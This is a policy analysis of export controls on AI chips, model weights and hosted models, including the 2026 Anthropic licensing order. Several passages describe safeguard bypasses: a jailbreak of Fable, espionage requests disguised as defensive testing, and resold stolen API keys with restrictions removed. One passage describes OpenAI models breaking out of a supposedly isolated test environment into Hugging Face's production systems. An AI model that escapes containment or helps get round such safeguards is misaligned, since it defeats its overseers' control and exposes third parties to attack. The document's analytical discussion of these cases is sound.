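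BIS had supported the bill, which suggests that it doubted its existing powers. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the agency has the authority to impose every part of the new rule. The requirement for chip suppliers looks fairly safe, because selling a server to a foreign data centre is plainly an export. The rule is weakest where it requires an operator that already owns its chips to get a licence merely to take on a new tenant. An operator might struggle to challenge this requirement in court, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

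### Reactions

BIS announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. If so, the officials who must now decide the applications may not like the rule much.

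Representative John Moolenaar, a critic of the H200 decision, called this measure "an important step" against gaps that he said China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Industry lawyers have concentrated on the threshold and the customer checks. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and to send BIS comments on how the agency adds up linked sites. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes investors and banks reassessing Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand.

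Malaysia has the most to lose in the region. It approved data-centre and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a worst-case estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the American restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. CIMB assumed that data centres would be disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction would be postponed. The loss would be modest for an economy growing at about 5 per cent a year, but it would fall heavily on Johor.

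Malaysian ministers have mostly promised to cooperate. The second finance minister said "We will comply", and the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rules if they wanted American chips. Johari has also asked Washington to explain what the rule means for services to third parties before his ministry instructs the country's 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was less accommodating. On 1 December he accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

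That position will be hard to maintain. The American data-centre control applies to the chips regardless of who owns the building, and a government that refuses to enforce it still cannot compel Nvidia to ship. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

### What a cloud company can see

Johari's ministry does not yet know which data centres have customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), finds this understandable because operators never had to disclose their customers and most have signed confidentiality agreements. The government now plans to make operators report their electricity use and the number of chips they import, but neither figure would identify their customers.

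The operators know more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies selling computing power could act as intermediaries for regulators by securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. A cloud company has each account's name, address and payment source, as well as the internet addresses from which people log in. It also meters use for billing, so it can work out how much of the 12 million TPP a customer is taking.

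Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can often tell large-scale training from the running of a finished model without reading the customer's data, using information they mostly have already. Training a large model usually keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A model that answers the public's questions is busier by day than by night and needs less traffic between chips across the whole data centre.

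But providers cannot normally see what a model is for. A chemistry model for a drug company and one for a weapons laboratory may produce the same bill and the same traffic pattern. Customers can encrypt their data, and recent Nvidia chips can hide it from the machine's owner even during processing. This makes the recommender exemption awkward, because training a recommender and training a language model can look alike from outside. A provider could ask to inspect the software, but few customers would welcome that.

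How much a provider knows about its customers' computing also depends on the contract. A company that rents out whole servers without managing them sees less than one that runs the software for its customers. In colocation, where the tenant installs its own servers and pays for space, power and cooling, the operator may know little beyond how much electricity the tenant uses. Tan notes that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. If the tenant rents its servers to others, only the tenant has the records that BIS wants.

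### Identifying customers in the United States

The new rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips there have not been exported. Under the rule, a Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Johor could rent the same number in Virginia.

Under an earlier proposal, the American government would at least have learned who such customers were. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. It would also have required them to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with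 cyberattacks, a requirement added by President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but his own 2021 order did not depend on it.

Customer identification would have been a modest control, since it would not have barred any Chinese customer from renting, and a customer could have used a company in a third country as a front. But BIS now expects foreign data centres to show their suppliers records of this kind, and these would be easier to demand from operators in Johor if operators in Virginia also had to keep them.

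### The cloud company and the arms broker

A cloud company resembles an arms broker in that it connects a restricted customer with a controlled product and knows more about the customer than the manufacturer does. It is much more useful to a regulator, however, because it keeps control of the product. Once Leonid Minin's weapons had reached Liberia, no paperwork could bring them back. A cloud company that discovers a false name can close the account within minutes and rent the chips to someone else. It also keeps logs, whereas a broker can make a deal in person and throw away the contract.

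A cloud company is supposed to investigate customers who pay it rent every month, so it has more money to lose by reporting one than an arms broker, who earns a commission once. A large American provider can afford to lose one customer, but a new company in Johor may have borrowed to build a data hall for a single Chinese customer. If it reports that customer, it may be unable to repay the loan, so it has a strong incentive to accept a weak explanation.

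Regulators can counter this by threatening to cut off chip supplies. An operator that wants next year's chips has to satisfy its supplier, and the presumption of knowledge gives the supplier a reason to be strict. The threat is much weaker against an owner that already has all the chips it intends to buy and plans to rent them out until they wear out.

Closing an account also comes too late to recover model weights the tenant has already downloaded, although it does deny the tenant further computing. During training, a tenant can save a copy of its model every few hours and download each one to Shenzhen.

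## Model weights: controlling something that can be copied

When a tenant in Shenzhen downloads a finished model from Johor, only a file crosses the border. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of national dependence on foreign AI (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per number, the file is about 2.8 terabytes. It would fit on one hard drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in under 40 minutes.

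An inspector may notice that a smuggled server is missing, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place. Nobody can recall the stolen copy, and a developer that finds its weights on a foreign computer cannot know how many other computers have them.

Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. Loading Kimi K3 at that size would fill the memory of 35 H100s, so chip controls limit what a thief can do with a very large model. They are much less effective for small models, some of which run on a laptop.

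### Blueprints and foreign colleagues

Arms law has long covered things that people can copy, because the design of a weapon may be worth more than the weapon. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "technical data", such as blueprints and manufacturing instructions for items on the Munitions List. An American company generally needs approval to email the drawings for an automatic rifle to a foreign factory, just as it would to ship the rifles.

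It also needs approval to show the drawings to a foreign engineer in Ohio. As under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the law treats this as an export to the engineer's own country, called a "deemed export." U.S. permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose.

In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. The Commerce Department extended this kind of control to AI in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner, even one in the United States, access to its two most advanced models.

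It is less clear whether the ordinary rules on technology cover weights. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of technical data includes "models" and "formulae", which could conceivably cover a trained AI model. But the control applies only to information that is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained to guide a missile would probably meet that test, but a general chatbot that a missile engineer finds useful probably would not. Brockmann adds that officials rarely see transfers of this kind and have to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

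Weights are also much closer to a finished product than blueprints are. Even with A. Q. Khan's knowledge of European centrifuges, Pakistan had to buy the parts and build a plant. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model the same day.

### Entry 4E091

The United States has explicitly put model weights on its control list once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, roughly 30 times the computing that DeepSeek used for V3. The count included later rounds of training as well as the first, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts the threshold at about double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the day, so the entry did not cover any model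 that existed at the time.

BIS (2025) required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. It presumed denial for any recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and 18 partners, mostly European and Asian allies. Companies from those 19 places could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere except China and other embargoed countries, provided they stored them at a site that met set security standards. The rule also exempted deemed exports to these companies' permanent regular employees, so a Chinese engineer on the staff of a Californian laboratory could go on working with its weights.

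The entry covered models trained abroad through the kind of "direct product" rule that brings Taiwanese chips under American law. If a French company trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France, it needed an American licence to send the weights out of the country, even if it had altered the model after training.

Published weights were exempt, because the EAR do not cover published technology. This exemption could also raise the threshold for private models. If the best published model was as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a developer needed no licence to export a private model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. A private model built on a published one was also exempt unless the company's own additional training exceeded a limit, which Perkins Coie gives as 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

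These exemptions make sense, since licensing a private model achieves little if a better one is free to download. They also meant that the entry protected only the lead closed models had over open ones. If a foreign company had published a model as good as the best American one, 4E091 would no longer have covered any models.

Entry 4E091 was never tested in practice, because the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule just before companies had to comply. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. For eighteen months, the law required licences for weights while officials had instructions to ignore the requirement. A rule of 19 November 2026 then deleted 4E091 and the provision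 on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight.

### The encryption dispute

An earlier American attempt to control exports of something easily copied, encryption software, lasted much longer. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and until 1996 the Munitions List included most strong encryption software. Companies could usually export ordinary commercial products only in a weakened version, typically with a 40-bit key. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one by trying them on idle computers for eight days.

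In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called PGP and gave it to friends, who put it on the internet. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which people could freely export, scan and turn back into working software.

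Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protected source code as speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but by then the government was relaxing its controls. President Clinton had moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list in 1996. A 1999 survey counted about 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and American companies were losing sales to them. In January 2000 the government let companies export most encryption products after a single review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the authorities.

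*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) places this retreat in a longer history of American controls on computing. Parts of that history apply directly to weights. One country's control did little once foreigners could get an equivalent elsewhere, and a fixed numerical limit was out of date within a few years. Once material had been published, prosecutors could at most punish the publisher.

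The largest difference between encryption software and model weights is how hard they are to recreate. The mathematics of strong encryption was in textbooks, and a good programmer anywhere could write a version in a few weeks. The weights of a leading model have to be produced by training, which takes thousands of chips. Printing the weights in a book, as was done with encryption code, would also be impractical, because at 3,000 numbers to a page, Kimi K3 would fill more than 900 million pages.

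The legal argument may be weaker as well. The judges in Bernstein relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, though no such case has settled whether publishing them is speech. Commercial interests also differ. Software companies fought the encryption rules because they wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, whereas developers of closed models want to keep their weights secret anyway, so a control on those weights places little burden on them. Developers who publish their weights are the ones in Zimmermann's position.

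### How good published models are

The effect of controls on closed weights depends on which models anyone can download. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

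One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and can earn partial credit. The other test simulates a company network of about 20 machines, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
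|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models but ahead of the previous month's strongest open model, GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone has given it initial access.

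The simulated network had no defenders and no alarms, so a real one would be harder to attack. The evaluators also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the table shows, so the difference between open and closed models is smaller for that customer.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a separate set of long attack exercises on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released during most of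 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

On these figures, perfect control of American closed weights would have kept a given level of cyber skill out of general circulation for about half a year. Even that delay is useful to defenders, who can use the better closed models to find and repair weaknesses first. The gap between closed and open models could widen again. AISI recorded unusually large jumps in two closed models in April 2026, and Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 suggests that open models had not yet matched them.

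4E091 would not have covered Kimi K3, even if Moonshot had trained it on American chips, because publishing the weights would have taken them outside the entry. TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* confirms that Moonshot later released them. A developer can also learn from a closed model without its weights by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's uneven results.

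### Whether to restrict publication

The main argument for restricting open release is that nobody can undo it. AISI points out that a developer that publishes its weights can never again monitor for misuse, ban a customer, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can also remove the refusals trained into the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which opposes restriction, cites a British finding that this can be done in minutes.

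Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers retrain them, as many do. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can inspect the retraining, test the result and close the customer's account.

Gomes's argument about access is stronger. He cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A hospital or ministry in most other countries has to either run a published model on its own servers or send its data abroad. If rich countries restrict publication without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody monitors use.

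Woodward and Rogoyski add a reason that applies to rich countries too. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic withdrew the two models from everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A published model protects against such a loss. AISI, which is worried about the risks of open weights, also lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and safety research among their benefits. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's defenders used open-weight models when OpenAI's models attacked the company in July 2026.

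Khlaaf and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody had substantiated the security case for limiting the release of model weights. They thought officials were preoccupied with the hypothetical risk of models helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and were neglecting the military uses of personal data in commercial models, open or closed. Their point about data still stands, but a published model has since completed a simulated network attack from start to finish, so the risk is no longer hypothetical, at least for cyberattacks.

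In 2024, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended collecting evidence on open models, including the gap in ability between open and closed ones, and comparing it with set thresholds to decide when to change policy. But a warning is useful only if it comes before the weights are published. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights, and neither the UK nor the US government had any power to stop a company in Beijing.

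The main objection to an American ban on open release is that the most capable open models now come from China, so a ban would remove American open models from the market and leave Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 available. A case for restriction remains if an American developer is about to publish a model well ahead of every open one, because its decision then determines who has the capability. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover both countries' developers.

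### Guarding the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to prevent their theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
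| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in a top-priority operation |

A company at level 3 should be able to keep out a criminal gang, but a determined foreign intelligence service would probably get in. The RAND team thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that developers would need government help to do so.

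Developers reveal little about their defences because details would help attackers. Anthropic gave one of the clearer accounts in May 2025, saying it expected its new measures to stop most attackers but had not designed them for the most capable state programmes or for sophisticated insiders. Its security was then somewhere near RAND's level 3, well short of what it would need against the Chinese or Russian government.

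OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt standards elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how OpenAI's models, running in a test environment the company believed was isolated, found an unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. They blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. No thief was involved, but a company that wrongly believes a test system is isolated could make the same mistake about its weights.

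The AI Diffusion Rule contained an unusually detailed official standard for guarding weights. BIS required dedicated storage devices, vetted staff, a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, yearly outside audits and windowless server rooms. It also limited how fast data could leave. If all the weights could leave through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow purpose, such as answering customers' questions. These standards were due to apply from January 2026, but by then BIS was not enforcing the rule. They were conditions for receiving weights or chips under the rule's exceptions, so a developer that kept its weights in California and did not seek an exception had no duty under the rule to guard them.

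That omission shows how badly export law fits closed weights, where the main problem is keeping the files secure. Licensing cannot stop spies, because they do not apply for licences. It can stop a developer from selling its weights to the wrong customer, but developers of closed models rarely want to sell them. A licence matters mostly when a company wants to keep a copy in a data centre abroad. The security of that copy then depends on how well the data centre and its staff protect it.

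Governments treat plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a similar way. Export rules apply, but most of the protection comes from guards, vetted staff and careful accounting at a limited number of sites. Operators measure their stock, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the records against it. The agency considers that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and a loss of that size should show up as a discrepancy between the records and the stock.

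Accounts of that kind are useless for weights, because copying weights removes nothing from the stock. A guard has to watch what leaves, which is why BIS limited the rate of output. Recovering stolen weights does not help much either. When Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994, the intended buyer could no longer get it, but police who seize a stolen hard drive cannot be sure that nobody has kept a copy. Gomes wants an international body for AI with a role similar to the IAEA's, and his plan relies on security features in the chips. Such a body could supervise chips much more easily than weights, because inspectors can count chips.

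Guarding weights is easier than guarding plutonium in one respect, because a developer has to protect each model for only a fairly short time. Plutonium stays usable in weapons for far longer than any government will last, while a stolen model may be no better than a free one within a year. However, protection has to start before the model is finished, since a thief can also take a copy saved partway through training.

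With 4E091 gone, the export regulations no longer set a standard for securing model weights. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the level of security.

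## Hosted models: controlling use without shipment

A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still sell hosted access to its model to anyone with an internet connection. Until June 2026 the American government left developers almost entirely free to choose their customers. Then, for 18 days, it required one developer to obtain export licences for its foreign users.

### The order of 12 June

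Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use it. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

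Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required an individual licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. That included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

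The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including American customers.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the bypass narrow and saying that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

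Officials explained little in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown the bypass was serious, that the administration had asked Anthropic to repair Fable or withdraw it, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the administration then turned to export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

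Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but others could check its main claim. It later named eight models, several much weaker than Fable, that could reproduce the most worrying result in the report. The government has not published a rebuttal, and Rozenshtein noted that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government had also quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of the company's models, which made some observers suspect a political motive.

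On 26 June a second letter exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but Fable stayed offline. The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without any public order.

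Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if it did not.

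### Is using a model an export?

The June letter rests on two legal grounds, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown carried by Mondaq. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that section before. The second is a rule that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

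For this purpose, BIS uses an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters are common in the chip trade and usually concern particular buyers. The breadth of this one was unprecedented. The rule on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to, for example, a Canadian accountant in Toronto.

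Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be controlling. The first is the model weights, which fit the export rules best. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the fault. The second is particular dangerous answers. The third is any use of the model, which is how Anthropic understood the order and is the hardest of the three positions to defend.

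The main difficulty in controlling hosted models is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own advice. In 2014 a company asked about software that customers use online without downloading it. BIS replied in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no software is exported, because the customer sends data to a server and receives processed data back. Hosted models work in almost exactly this way. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) that BIS still did not treat cloud services as exports in January 2026. Many in Congress evidently shared this reading, since the bill in that title was meant to change the policy.

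The old opinions leave the government some room to control hosted services. The 2014 letter adds that "there may be export of technology in this context", even without an export of software. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned that an American who provides an uncontrolled service still needs a licence if they know it will directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. But this restriction depends on what the provider knows about a particular customer. In the same opinion, BIS told cloud companies that they did not have to ask their customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have needed to know.

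The government could argue that a capable model is more than software because using it resembles questioning an expert, and American law already treats some conversations between an engineer and a foreigner as exports. Reddie (2026) describes this argument in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* and considers it unsettled. Mayer Brown identifies a gap in the argument, which is that information counts as controlled technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) only if it is "required" to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the letter did not name one.

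No court has settled the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued over the order. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It dropped the case in July, after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Based on the published advice, the critics have the better argument about mere use. That argument made little practical difference because Anthropic complied within hours. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a judge.

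### Controlled information in the answers

Sending a particular answer may be an export even if using the model is not. Suppose an engineer in a restricted country asks a hosted model for help with a radar on the Munitions List. The weights stay on a server in Virginia, but the answer might contain the kind of technical data that an American radar company would need a licence to email.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers a model's answer if it contains controlled information. Both the EAR and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) define controlled information by what people can do with it, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model produced it.

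The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models disclose controlled information. Working with a specialist who used to classify items for the State Department, it asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about weapons, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of the Munitions List. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them, so they may have been wrong. The test shows that models can produce such information, but it didn't measure how often they do.

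Developers might reply that their models learned from public sources, since neither set of regulations controls published information. That exclusion will cover many answers, but a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. The ITAR recognise only certain kinds of publication, such as sale in bookshops or availability in public libraries. An answer to one customer is also a private message, even if anyone can open an account.

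It is less clear who the exporter would be. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* names the developer, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a developer whose customer tricked the model could still be liable. The developer might have a defence in BIS's 2009 opinion, which held that a cloud company does not become the exporter when a customer sends the results of its own computing abroad. That defence looks weak, because the cloud customer supplied the program and the data, whereas someone using a hosted model supplies only a question, and the knowledge in the answer comes from the developer's product.

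Compliance would be very hard. An expert may need hours to decide whether a single document is controlled, while a model answers in seconds. The decision also depends on the recipient. An answer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada might need one for a South African in the United States, and the government might forbid it entirely for a Russian in Russia. Customers can lie about their nationality or location. A developer could block every question about a controlled subject, but those subjects include much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing.

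Developers can manage the risk better among their own staff, who often use new models before the safeguards are complete. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt the "technology control plans" that universities and defence companies already use for foreign employees, which include screening, training and records of who has seen what. For public use, it proposes setting strict expectations only for the most sensitive technologies and making allowances for information that foreign models will provide anyway.

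### Access that another government can withdraw

America's allies cared less about the legal argument than about the speed of the shutdown. Businesses there that had built Fable into their work lost it mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that these businesses usually had no contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

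A customer who falls out with the provider of a hosted model can lose all access to it the same day. An army that falls out with its rifle supplier keeps the rifles, and though it may run short of parts after a few years, it can use that time to find another source.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe decided that it wanted its own system even though the United States had not cut off an ally.

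Most countries cannot copy that response because the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and published models that a country runs on its own machines. The research institute CEPA reports that European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" suppliers, and Chinese companies are the obvious alternative. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing future models, but it could not take back copies people already have.

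### How developers check their customers

Developers controlled access themselves for years before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from there. A developer can check a customer's IP address, phone number and payment card. These checks stop casual users, but a customer can borrow a card and route the connection through another country.

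Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or other unsupported regions, wherever the customer operates. BIS adopted a similar ownership test for its Entity List in the same month. Both rules share a weakness in that they depend on knowing who owns the shares.

Some developers check identity documents. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require one person's government ID from organisations that wanted to use certain advanced models through its API, and each ID could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes false accounts harder to create, but it does not reveal the nationality of everyone who works for the organisation, which is what the June order required. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers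 and their customers to consider whether they now needed such controls.

Fable and Mythos are an example of tiered access, in which a developer gives the public a restricted version of a model and trusted customers a fuller one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the September versions, with Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Arms exporters do something similar, as when the Soviet Union sold its allies T-72 tanks with poorer armour than its own. But a buyer could not restore the armour, whereas the public version of a model still has its full abilities, and only the safeguards keep users from them.

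Those safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers as they pass and block an answer when they detect something dangerous. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable sends some requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who gets slightly past the limit should reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model and accepted that it would annoy honest programmers.

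Anthropic continues monitoring after a conversation ends. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to defeat the safeguards, and says this policy has lost it goodwill with customers. The company admits that no developer can make a model entirely resistant to such attempts. It hopes to make serious bypasses take substantial resources to find and to shut them down quickly.

### False customers

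Monitoring a hosted model lets its developer cut off misuse, but sometimes only after harm is done. In an early case, Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that a group it attributed to the Chinese state was using its coding model for espionage against about 30 organisations. The operators disguised their requests as defensive testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims, which no arms manufacturer could have done. But its ban on customers in China had not kept the group out, and the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

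Other users avoid the checks by buying access to an account that has already passed them, and the account may be stolen. Microsoft sued a group over such sales in December 2024. It alleged that the members had collected customers' access keys, used them to reach AI models that Microsoft hosts, removed some of the restrictions and sold this less restricted access with instructions. The developer or host sees a genuine customer's account with more activity than usual, and the customer may not discover the theft until the bill arrives.

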